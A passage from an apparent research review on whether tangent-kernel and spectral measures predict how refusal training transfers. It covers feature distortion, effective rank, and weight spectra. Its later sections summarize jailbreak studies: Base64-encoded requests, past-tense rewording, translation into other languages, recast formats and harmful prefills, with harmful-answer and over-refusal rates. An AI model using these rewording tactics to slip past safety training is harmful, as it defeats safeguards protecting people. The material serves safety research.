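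Their theory uses a linear network, $f(x)=v^\top Bx$, where $B$ turns an input into pretrained features and $v$ is the head. Let $e_j$ be the output minus the target on training input $x_j$. For squared loss, the gradient for the features is

$$\nabla_B=2\sum_j e_j\,v\,x_j^\top .$$

Every term contains a training input $x_j$. If a direction $u$ is at right angles to every training input, then $x_j^\top u=0$ for all $j$ and $Bu$ never changes. Training therefore changes the features only along directions present in the training data, but the head applies to every input. The head is fitted to the changed features, so it gives wrong answers on inputs whose features did not change.

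Suppose each input has two coordinates and the correct output is their sum. The pretrained model already has the right feature, $B=(1,1)$, so a head of $v=1$ would be correct on every input. Every training input is $(1,0)$, with target 1. Gradient descent with very small steps changes $v$ and the first entry of $B$ together, keeping the difference of their squares constant, until their product is 1.

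| Starting head | Final head | Output on $(1,0)$ | Output on $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1, from linear probing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three models fit the training data perfectly, but only the last is right on the unfamiliar input. Linear probing finds the correct head before the features can change, so no training error remains to distort them. Stopping early would not fix the first model, because its head rises from 0 to 0.79 and never reaches 1.

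Kumar and colleagues proved a general lower bound that holds throughout training:

$$\sqrt{\text{test error}}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt k}\,\frac{\min(\varphi,\varphi^2/\|v_\star\|)}{(1+\|v_\star\|)^2}-\epsilon\right).$$

There are $k$ features, and $v_\star$ is the ideal head. The quantity $\varphi^2=|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2-(v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ measures the error of the starting head $v_0$. The distance between the pretrained and ideal features is at most $\epsilon$, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $xx^\top$ over the test inputs $x$. Finally, $\theta$ is the largest principal angle between the input directions the features use and the directions missing from the training data.

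This bound depends on which directions are missing, how the pretrained features relate to them, and where the head starts. The spectrum of the training inputs does not appear in it. The bound is uninformative when the pretrained features are poor, because a large $\epsilon$ makes the right-hand side negative.

### The evidence for feature distortion

Kumar and colleagues tested pretrained image models on ten distribution shifts, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs, clipart and paintings. The models' average accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

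| Method | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on two of the ten shifts, both from attempts to reproduce the original dataset closely. With early stopping, fine-tuning still did worse on average, even when the researchers used the shifted test images to choose the stopping point and learning rate. It averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

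These results support training the head first, but the evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. On one set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The linear theory predicts no movement in directions missing from training. Training the head first cut both distances by a factor of about 17 or more, so it could help by changing the features less overall, as well as by reducing the distortion between familiar and unfamiliar images.

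Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, applied the idea to RoBERTa. They split the tangent kernel into one part from training the head and another from training the features. The second part grows with the square of the norm of the head's weights, while the change in the features grows only in proportion to the norm. Doubling the norm therefore lets the model make the same change to its output with half the change in its features.

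On the implication task RTE, linear probing raised the norm of the head from 0.78 to 31. Fine-tuning with LoRA then moved the features by 4.6, compared with 10.6 without linear probing first. On CB, a similar task, linear probing raised the test score of regression with the full tangent kernel from 79.8% to 86.3%. A forecast for this method should therefore use the kernel computed after training the head. However, Tomihari and Sato derived their explanation by assuming a single pass of training with a fixed kernel, so it cannot describe large changes in the features.

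In Kumar and colleagues' theory, fine-tuning distorts features because the output layer starts out random. Refusal training normally keeps the language model's existing output layer, so the theory applies more directly to safety classifiers and reward models with a new output layer. Fine-tuning could still distort a chat model's features if its outputs start far from their targets, but the theorem is about linear models and doesn't establish this for language models.

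### Following the kernel as it changes

One reply to these criticisms is that a model can learn features and still behave like a kernel method, if the theory allows the kernel to depend on the task. In *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) derived such kernels for infinitely wide Bayesian networks and for infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. These kernels had lower test loss on benchmark datasets than lazy-regime kernels.

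The equations determine the adapted kernel from the training problem, so a researcher doesn't have to train a network to find it. In principle, this allows a forecast that includes feature learning. But the gradient-descent version assumes random initialization, and a theory of safety fine-tuning would have to start from a pretrained model whose features have no simple formula.

Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied how the kernel changes at the *edge of stability*. With a large learning rate $\eta$, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's curvature rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. For squared loss, this eigenvalue closely tracks the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel. Jiang and colleagues measured how well the kernel matches the training targets using

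$$\text{alignment}=\frac{y^\top\mathbf K y}{\|y\|^2\,\|\mathbf K\|_F},$$

where $\|\mathbf K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Higher learning rates led to higher final alignment in several kinds of network, including a small vision transformer.

Their theory of a two-layer linear network explains why. After an early stage of training, the kernel is approximately

$$\mathbf K\approx c^2X^\top X+m\,\hat y\hat y^\top,$$

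where $X^\top X$ holds the similarities between the inputs, $\hat y$ is the target scaled to length 1, and $c^2$ and $m$ change during training. When the largest eigenvalue rises too high, the outputs overshoot their targets back and forth along the leading direction. This lowers $c^2$ but raises $m$, giving more weight to the part of the kernel that matches the target.

Suppose $X^\top X$ has eigenvalues 9 and 1 for two training examples, and the target lies entirely along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. With $c^2=1$ and $m=0$, the alignment is 0.11. If $c^2$ falls to $1/9$ and $m$ rises to $80/9$, the kernel again has eigenvalues 9 and 1, so a developer who tracked only the spectrum would see no change. But the target now lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 9, and the alignment is 0.99. With a ridge of 1, kernel regression would fit 50% of the target in the first case and 90%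 in the second.

The experiments showed a milder version of this. In the linear network, larger learning rates turned the leading eigenvectors towards the target without substantially changing the normalized eigenvalues. In a four-layer network trained on about 2,000 photographs, alignment rose by 0.0029 to 0.0065 per step while the largest eigenvalue was falling. When that eigenvalue was rising, alignment changed by an average of between −0.0014 and 0.0003 per step.

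As in the toy model of refusal, transfer depends on the kernel between training prompts and unfamiliar ones as well as on alignment with the training targets. Better alignment therefore does not guarantee transfer, and a developer would have to track that kernel separately.

A kernel measured at the end of safety training also comes too late to forecast how that training transfers, though it could help explain a failure. Any later fine-tuning starts from this kernel, so it might help forecast whether refusal persists, unless curvature moves that later training into safety-relevant directions.

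### Which kinds of post-training change features most?

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The supervised models imitated a larger model's worked solutions, while the reinforcement-learning models generated their own and received rewards for correct final answers.

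They compared features using *crosscoders*, small networks that learn to rebuild the activations of several models from one shared list of features. A crosscoder learns a separate vector for each feature in each model, and the relative sizes of these vectors give a score that indicates which model the feature belongs to. A score of 0.5 means the original and fine-tuned models share the feature equally, and a score near 1 means it is almost unique to the fine-tuned model.

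After both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, most features were shared with the original model. But supervised fine-tuning produced many features with scores above 0.8, along with some that were almost unique to the original model, while reinforcement learning produced few of either. Many of the 50 most distinctive features from supervised fine-tuning appeared early in training and stayed, whereas the top 50 from reinforcement learning kept changing until late in training.

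The supervised models also lost more of their other abilities. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. It scored 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 76.1% after reinforcement learning, although the two methods led to similar scores on the MATH500 mathematics test (69.2% and 71.4%).

Shi and colleagues attribute these differences solely to the type of training, but they used a learning rate 50 times higher for supervised fine-tuning ($5\times10^{-5}$) than for reinforcement learning ($10^{-6}$). The supervised models also learned from another model's writing, while the reinforcement learning models learned from their own. Either the learning rate or the source of the text could account for much of the change in features. A fairer comparison would match the learning rates, or at least how far the parameters moved, and would include supervised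 training on the model's own correct solutions.

They also tried to show that certain features are the reason reinforcement learning generalizes better. Switching these features off made the trained models fail on questions they had answered correctly, and amplifying them made the original models answer some of those questions correctly. However, they tested only questions that the original model had got wrong and the trained model had got right, so any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score or raise the original's. On four-option science questions from OpenBookQA, amplification let Qwen2.5-7B answer 12.5% of these questions correctly, less than the 25% expected from random guessing.

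If the main result also holds for safety training, it is a problem for kernel forecasts, because supervised fine-tuning has the fixed targets that the theory requires but may change the features more than reinforcement learning does. The result may not carry over, though, because Shi and colleagues trained on mathematics and examined only a middle layer. Lu, Xu and colleagues found that the relative influence between groups of prompts stayed fairly stable during refusal training. Crosscoder scores also don't measure the tangent kernel, so a few new features could change refusal a lot, or many could barely change it.

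## Do effective rank and spectral decay track transfer?

Effective rank and spectral decay summarize how a model's activations vary, and researchers can compute both without labels. Both change during post-training. In one experiment, fine-tuning seemed to transfer less well when it started from models with a higher effective rank, but those models had also been pretrained for longer. The spectra of weight matrices are even less informative, because post-training can change a model's behaviour substantially while leaving these spectra almost unchanged.

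### Two ways to summarize a spectrum

Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of the activation covariance, and let $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ be the share of the variance along direction $i$. Then

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank is 4 if four directions have equal variance, and 1.18 if one direction has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each.

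Li and colleagues use this formula for language models. Work on image models usually applies it to the singular values of the activations instead, as in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026). For centred activations, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. The cloud of points with variances of 9 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.38 when calculated from the eigenvalues and 1.75 when calculated from the singular values, so figures from different studies are often not comparable.

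The *decay exponent* $\alpha$, also called α-ReQ, describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink when sorted from largest to smallest, assuming they follow a power law, $\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=1$, the second eigenvalue is 1/2 of the first, and the third is 1/3 of the first. If there are 1,000 directions, the leading one has 13% of the variance, and the effective rank is about 180. With $\alpha=2$ and the same number of directions, the leading one has 61%, and the effective rank is about 5. Researchers estimate $\alpha$ by fitting a straight line to the eigenvalues on logarithmic axes, and the result can depend on which part of the spectrum they fit.

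### Why researchers wanted measures without labels

Both measures became popular for image models trained without labels. Such training can fail through *dimensional collapse*, where nearly all the variance ends up in a few directions and effective rank is therefore low. *RankMe* (2022) proposed using effective rank to choose the model that would do best on later tasks. The rationale is that more useful directions make it easier to separate classes with a linear rule.

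Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, found that activation spectra often follow a power law and suggested using its exponent, $\alpha$, to judge representations on unlabelled data. They noted that recordings from the visual cortex have an exponent of about 1. Later work argued that 1 is also the best value for neural networks, partly because of a theorem about linear networks with infinitely many directions. Effective rank and $\alpha$ can therefore give conflicting results, since reducing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the effective rank, which should be an improvement, but moves $\alpha$ away from its supposed optimum.

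Arputharaj and colleagues compared these and other label-free measures with the accuracy of 260 image models on six datasets. Each measure's reliability depended on the models' architecture and training objective. They suspected that effective rank detects collapse well but measures quality less well, because it counts every direction with high variance, including those irrelevant to the task.

An experiment in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) supports that suspicion. Kakati trained small networks on artificial images generated from three known factors and measured how well a linear readout could recover those factors from the activations. In nine of ten runs, the readout's accuracy fell abruptly and never returned to its peak, while effective rank rose. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest effective rank lost a median of 0.21 in $R^2$, the same as taking the last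 checkpoint. The decay exponent did better because it moved away from 1 in the declining runs, but it also favoured early checkpoints in healthy runs, where the last checkpoint was nearly the best. These results come from one image generator, and networks trained with a different objective on the same images did not decline.

### Effective rank during post-training

Li and colleagues measured effective rank through the three stages of the Tülu 3.1 recipe on Llama-3.1-8B. Effective rank rose throughout supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell throughout reinforcement learning with verifiable (rule-based) rewards. The decay exponent moved the opposite way. Li and colleagues point out that DPO's loss has the same form as the contrastive losses used for image models, which also raise effective rank.

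They connect the fall in rank during reinforcement learning to a loss of variety in the model's answers. On mathematics competition problems, the model after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning solved more problems than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts, but fewer with 256. If this explanation is right, a lower rank goes with more reliable answers and fewer alternative ones. That could help or harm refusal, depending on which behaviour becomes more reliable.

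Pretraining results suggest that a rise or fall in effective rank is not good or bad in itself. In the Pythia and OLMo-2 models, effective rank fell briefly, then rose two- to threefold, then fell again. Accuracy on the SciQ science quiz improved during both the rise and the later fall. Across pretraining checkpoints, the correlation between effective rank and SciQ accuracy was between −0.62 and −0.89, so higher rank went with lower accuracy, the opposite of what the rationale for image models suggests.

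### The Anthropic-HH experiment

The most direct evidence about transfer comes from an experiment on OLMo-2-1B. Li and colleagues took checkpoints from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each one on about 161,000 conversations from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used supervised training on only the preferred responses and repeated it with five random seeds.

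Li and colleagues then measured the loss on held-out Anthropic-HH conversations and on AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions and responses. Longer pretraining lowered the loss on Anthropic-HH, but on AlpacaFarm the loss stopped improving or became slightly worse. Effective rank rose over the same checkpoints, and they suggest that the extra directions help the model memorize its training examples but make it less robust.

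For a second comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of each checkpoint on AlpacaFarm. A language model compared the two copies' answers to the AlpacaEval chat questions, with a correction for length. The copy trained on Anthropic-HH won 14% of the comparisons when pretraining was short and 9% when it was long.

The Anthropic-HH model's win rate could have fallen because its opponent improved, even if the model itself did not get worse. The opponent came from the same checkpoint and had trained on data closer to the test. Li and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the judge could tell the two models apart more easily. They also compared Anthropic-HH models from intermediate checkpoints with the one from the final checkpoint. Those from late in pretraining won nearly half the time, so their chat answers were about as good as the final model's. The experiment is therefore better evidence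 that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to its fine-tuning data than that it makes the model worse.

A more serious problem is that effective rank and length of pretraining increased together. Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that very long pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its parameters and therefore harder to fine-tune. This could produce the same results even if effective rank had no influence. A developer could make the same prediction by counting pretraining tokens, without computing a spectrum. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need models with equally long pretraining but different effective ranks, or a way to change one model's effective rank before fine-tuning.

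Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational". Their experiment also tests safety only indirectly. Anthropic-HH contains conversations about harmful requests, but they measured loss and chat quality, and a model could do worse on both and still refuse as many harmful requests.

They also suggest that the rise in rank during supervised fine-tuning is evidence of lazy training with a nearly diagonal tangent kernel. With such a kernel, learning one example would hardly affect the others, which would limit transfer. But a large change in activations would normally be evidence against lazy training. Measuring the kernel on pairs of training and test prompts would test this directly.

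### Weight spectra hardly change

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, looked at weights instead of activations. They studied 12 post-training sequences, covering supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they computed the cosine similarity between the lists of singular values before and after training. The average was above 0.9999 for every training stage.

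Even a cosine this high can miss changes in the singular values, because it stays at 1 if training doubles all of them, and small ones have little influence on it. A stricter measure is the largest change in any singular value as a share of the matrix's largest one. This averaged 8.6% in the most extreme supervised run and less than 0.04% in every stage that followed supervised fine-tuning. Still, the spectrum changed far less than the weights did. In that extreme run, the update was 29% as large as the original weights, while the cosine of 0.99993 corresponds to a change of about 1.2% in the shape of the spectrum.

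To find out which changes mattered, Qi, Tang and Zhu split each update into parts. A pretrained weight matrix can be written as $W=U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are the input directions it reads, the columns of $U$ are the output directions it writes, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, or gains, that connect them. For an update $\Delta W$, they computed

$$P=U^\top\,\Delta W\,V.$$

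The diagonal of $P$ changes the gains. The off-diagonal entries connect inputs to different outputs, which the paper calls rotation. The part of the update that $U$ and $V$ cannot express lets the layer read or write directions it previously did not use.

They then removed the diagonal part from every matrix and tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks. This removes the change in singular values to a first approximation, although the remaining entries can still alter them slightly. For 24 of the 25 training stages that had improved the average score by at least one point, the model without the diagonal part scored within 4.3 points of the full model. In one of the clearest cases, supervised fine-tuning had raised MiMo-7B from 9.6% to 65.6%, and it scored 66.8% without the diagonal part.

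The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its score fell from 49.2% to 28.9%. It often got stuck reconsidering its answer, and its average answer contained 172 "Wait" tokens, up from 46. Changes in singular values can therefore matter when training changes a model drastically.

The other 24 results are weaker evidence than their number suggests. In 7 of the 25 stages, the whole improvement was smaller than 4.3 points, so a model could have lost all of it and still passed. The diagonal part was large in only two stages, both supervised. In the other 23, it was at most 1.1% of the update's squared size, and removing a random part of the same size also had little effect, so those stages can't show whether singular values are especially unimportant. One of the two supervised stages was the exception above. In the other, removing the diagonal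 part lowered performance by 4.3 points, compared with 15.2 for a random part of equal size, which is better evidence that rotation mattered more.

None of the benchmarks measured refusal or honesty. Several of the models were trained for general conversation, and mathematics scores barely reflect what that training teaches. Mistral-7B's score rose only from 3.6% to 5.7%. The results may not hold for safety training, although Jain and colleagues' finding about the null space also suggests a change in directions.

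### How the same eigenvalues can produce different behaviour

The effective rank of a model's activations can rise while its weight spectra stay the same, because activations depend on how the weights line up with the inputs. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first records whether a prompt uses a familiar phrasing and has a variance of 9, and the second records whether the request is harmful and has a variance of 1. Compare two layers:

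$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both layers have singular values of 2 and 1, but the second spreads its activations much more evenly. The first layer doubles the phrasing coordinate, so its outputs have variances of 36 for phrasing and 1 for harm, and an effective rank of 1.13. The second doubles the harm coordinate instead, so its outputs have variances of 9 for phrasing and 4 for harm, and an effective rank of 1.85.

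Suppose the model refuses when the first output is high. With $W$ it refuses familiar phrasings, and with $W'$ it refuses harmful requests. A developer could tell from the rise in effective rank that something had changed, but would see the same rise if training had gone from $W'$ to $W$ on prompts where harm had the larger variance. The developer needs to know which directions the model uses, as in the earlier toy model of refusal, where equal training spectra led to different transfer.

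The example also shows how Li and colleagues' measurements can be consistent with those of Qi, Tang and Zhu. A layer's output covariance is $W\Sigma_{\text{in}}W^\top$, where $\Sigma_{\text{in}}$ is the covariance of its inputs, and small rotations in many layers can add up. But the two studies mostly examined different models, and neither measured both kinds of spectrum on the same training run.

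In older work, Martin and Mahoney (2018) used random matrix theory to describe how weight spectra change during training. Their paper, *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, reported that the spectra of large, well-trained networks have *heavy tails*, with more very large eigenvalues than random weights would produce. They proposed that the tail's exponent reflects how well training has regularized the network. But if the large singular values barely change during post-training, as Qi, Tang and Zhu found, an exponent fitted to them will barely change either, even when the model's behaviour changes a lot. An exponent computed from the pretrained weights would also be the same for every fine-tuning dataset, so it couldn't help a developer choose between them.

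### False refusals and repetitive safety data

Two studies connect spectral measurements to refusal. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that refusals in safety datasets are repetitive. In one dataset, only 4.8% of two-word sequences in the responses were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. The researchers suspected that models memorize the stock phrases and then repeat them in response to harmless prompts.

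They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 examples each, varying the share of safety data. For each model, they collected last-token activations for many prompts, from all layers together, and computed the directions of greatest variance. They focused on the third direction because they estimated that the activations had about three dimensions. Their alignment score is the absolute cosine between this direction and the third direction in the model fine-tuned without safety data.

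| Share of safety data | Alignment score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 79% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 70% | 0.83 | 81% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

Across all 11 mixtures, false refusals correlate at −0.94 with the alignment score and at 0.88 with the share of safety data, which the developer knows before training. With so few models, this small difference in strength is weak evidence that the alignment score adds information beyond the share of safety data. The score is also available only after training, when the developer could count refusals directly. Since the model trained on no safety data already refused 63% of the harmless prompts, repetitive safety data cannot be the only cause of false refusals.

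The alignment score concerns a direction, but Liu and colleagues also make a claim about the eigenvalues, that safety data concentrates variance in a few directions and that this concentration causes false refusals. To test a remedy, they added a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{VCL}}=-\frac{\sum_{j\le k}\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2},$$

where the $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of the activations in a group of middle layers. With this term, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model handled correctly rose from 51% to 86%, and its safety scores also improved.

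The abstract describes this term as a penalty on concentrated variance, but the formula rewards concentration. With $k=1$, variances of 9 and 1 give a loss of −0.9, while variances of 5 and 5 give −0.5, so training favours the more concentrated spectrum. The paper's explanation of the method also describes the term as encouraging concentration. If the researchers used this formula, they reduced false refusals by increasing the concentration they had blamed for them. The term may still work, perhaps by keeping the main directions stable, but the result doesn't support using concentration as a warning sign.

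### Optimizing an eigenvalue

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, changed an eigenvalue deliberately and measured refusals afterwards. Their eigenvalue describes the effect of a written safety instruction, such as one telling the model to refuse dangerous requests. Let $A_0$ be the activation entering a layer's feedforward part at the last token of a request without the instruction, and $A_1$ the activation with it. The matrix

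$$S=I+\frac{(A_1-A_0)A_0^\top}{\|A_0\|^2}$$

turns $A_0$ into $A_1$. All its eigenvalues are 1 except possibly one, which is

$$\lambda=\frac{\langle A_1,A_0\rangle}{\|A_0\|^2}.$$

If $A_0=(1,0)$ and $A_1=(1.2,\,0.5)$, then $\lambda=1.2$. But if $A_1=(1,\,0.5)$, then $\lambda=1$, even though the instruction has changed the activation. An eigenvalue of 1 therefore indicates no effect only if the two activations point in nearly the same direction. Dherin and colleagues report that they usually do.

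They searched for instructions that minimize

$$-\,\mathbb E_{\text{harmful}}\big[\lambda^2\big]+\rho\;\mathbb E_{\text{harmless}}\big[(1-\lambda^2)^2\big].$$

The first term strengthens the instruction's effect on harmful requests, the second keeps $\lambda$ near 1 on harmless ones, and the coefficient $\rho$ balances the two. The method leaves the model's weights fixed and changes only the instruction, either by adding text to it or by adjusting the vectors that represent its tokens.

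With the original instruction, Gemma 3 1B complied with 13.8% of harmful requests and refused 19.6% of harmless ones. Without any instruction, it complied with 26.5% of harmful requests and refused 11.6% of harmless ones. When $\rho$ was 5 or less, it complied with fewer than 2% of harmful requests but refused more than half of the harmless ones. Intermediate values of $\rho$ could lower both rates. On 100 new pairs of requests, the best instruction with adjusted vectors reduced harmful compliance by 3.9 points and false refusals by 4.0 points, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero.

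Intervening on the eigenvalue gives stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't isolate the eigenvalue, because optimizing an instruction also changes other features of the activations. Of the 65 readable instructions that improved both measures during the search, only 31 did so on new requests. The alternative method, appending adjustable vectors to the fixed instruction, never improved both.

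The study concerns prompting, so it provides no evidence about how fine-tuning changes refusal. It also found no version of the method that transferred consistently to all the outside benchmarks. A more useful test for forecasting would compute $\lambda$ on unfamiliar requests and check whether it predicts the model's refusals better than a simple classifier of harmful requests does.

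## Where does refusal training transfer, and where is it shallow?

Refusal training usually carries over to harmful requests on new topics and often to new languages. It has failed on requests written in another tense or an unusual format, and when the answer already begins with harmful text. In two of these cases, a few hundred extra examples fixed most of the problem. Tangent-kernel theory can account for many of these results, but nobody computed the kernel before training, so every spectral explanation is an after-the-fact interpretation.

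### Capabilities that outrun safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety-trained models answer requests they should refuse. One is that a prompt can set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. The other is *mismatched generalization*, in which a model can follow a kind of request that its safety training did not cover.

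Wei and colleagues' clearest example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read it, and they answered some encoded requests that they refused in plain English. Encoding the request mattered more than asking for an encoded answer. Wei and colleagues had no access to the companies' safety data, so they could only assume that it contained no encoded requests. They warned that the problem could get worse as larger models gain abilities that safety training does not cover.

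Mismatched generalization requires that a model can follow a request and that its refusal training doesn't transfer to it. A tangent kernel for the refusal score can help predict only whether refusal transfers. If the model fails to refuse, whether it gives a harmful answer depends on how well it can decode the request, which a forecaster would have to measure separately. A low rate of harmful answers can therefore mean either that refusal transferred or that the model couldn't understand the requests.

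### A change of tense

Refusal training can fail to transfer even when a request is reworded in ordinary English. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each as a question about the past. With a single try per request, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests and 57% of the reworded ones.

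Rewording a request changes its tense and also turns commands into questions, so a repeat of the experiment in the future tense serves as a partial control. The table gives the percentage of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in up to 20 rewordings, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 61 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 25 | 74 |
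| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 5 | 53 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 11 | 27 |

For GPT-4o, most of the increase also appears in the future tense, so much of it probably comes from the rewording or the repeated tries. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nearly all of the increase is specific to the past tense. The appendix's prompt for the future-tense condition contains an instruction to use the past tense, presumably a copying error. Part of the increase may also be reasonable, since many questions about history deserve an answer. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the past-tense figure for GPT-4o was 65%. These models date from 2024, and current models may have very different rates.

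Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests. They fine-tuned it on refusals of 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 2% of the mixture, harmful answers to past-tense requests fell from 74% to 24%, while refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, harmful answers fell to zero, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose to 22%.

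The earlier toy model of refusal could explain why so few examples were enough, since a few exceptions in that model separated harm from familiar phrasing. But it also predicts that harmful requests in a new phrasing reduce over-refusal, and here over-refusal rose. A third feature that is active in every prompt would explain the rise, because each extra refusal in the mixture would increase the refusal score on every prompt.

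Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that refusal transfers between languages because a model represents a sentence and its translation similarly, while different tenses need different representations. In kernel terms, a direct request should have a larger kernel value with its translation than with its past-tense version. A researcher could test this before any training.

### Gaps between languages in current models

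Newer measurements show that refusal training transfers unevenly between languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) removed the harmful words from 200 harmful English requests in the HarmBench benchmark, translated the resulting templates into 59 other languages, and filled the gaps with harmful words in each language. They also filled the same gaps with innocent words to make matching harmless requests. A separate language model judged the answers.

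| Model | Harmful answers, original English (%) | Harmful answers, translated (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |

The first three models look equally safe in English, but Olmo is much less safe in translation. A baseline that assumes equal refusal rates works for Qwen but not for Olmo. A spectral forecast would be useful if it could distinguish those two models in advance. Olmo would make a good test case because its developers publish its training data and checkpoints.

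Llama gave more harmful answers in English, which conflicts with the simplest version of mismatched generalization. The direction of the gap can also depend on the requests. On a second set of 500 requests, Gemma's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.8% in English to 3.2% in translation. Small gaps depend on the judge too. By the main judge's labels, the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus gave 4.1 percentage points more harmful answers in translation, but by the labels of one of two alternative judges, it gave 1.6 points fewer. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so the last column probably overstates over-refusal.

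Neuwinger and colleagues also replaced generic details in the requests with local ones, such as the names of real groups and institutions, and kept the rest of the wording fixed. The two versions drew harmful answers about equally often, but of the requests that did so in either version, only 40 to 45% did so in both. Kernel theory in its usual form predicts averages, so even an accurate prediction of the failure rate would miss this difference.

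Format still affects whether some current models give harmful answers. Apertus-70B gave harmful answers to 6.0% of localized requests on their own, but to 30.9% across ten kinds of surrounding text that recast the request. Qwen3.5-27B stayed below 0.1%.

### Transfer to languages outside the training set

The same study contains some of the best evidence of positive transfer. Neuwinger and colleagues trained three smaller models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones in 44 languages, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. They then tested the models on HarmBench requests in 16 other languages, so both the requests and the languages were new to the models.

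| Model | Trained languages, before and after (%) | New languages, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |

The average makes this transfer look more uniform than it was. Many of the new languages have close relatives in the training set. Bosnian, for example, is close to Croatian and Serbian, and Galician is close to Portuguese. Results for more distant languages were sometimes worse. In Apertus-8B, harmful answers fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. A kernel account would predict a pattern like this if related languages share more gradient directions, but language families alone would predict it too. To improve on that simpler prediction, the kernel would have to predict the exceptions to the family pattern.

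The results for individual languages also fit the two conditions for mismatched generalization. Before the extra training, Olmo-3-7B gave harmful answers to 8.5% of requests in French, 38.6% in Korean and 4.1% in Welsh. One interpretation is that its original safety training carried over to French, that it understood Korean but had learned less about refusing in that language, and that its Welsh was too poor to give a useful answer to a harmful request.

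Olmo's rate of harmful answers in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was one of the 44 training languages. This seems to have happened because the model became better at answering in Amharic. The training data included helpful answers to harmless requests, which may have taught the model to respond in Amharic faster than it learned when to refuse. A kernel for the refusal score alone would have predicted fewer harmful answers.

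### Refusal after a harmful start

Transfer can also fail within a single answer, because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues measured this change at each position $k$ with

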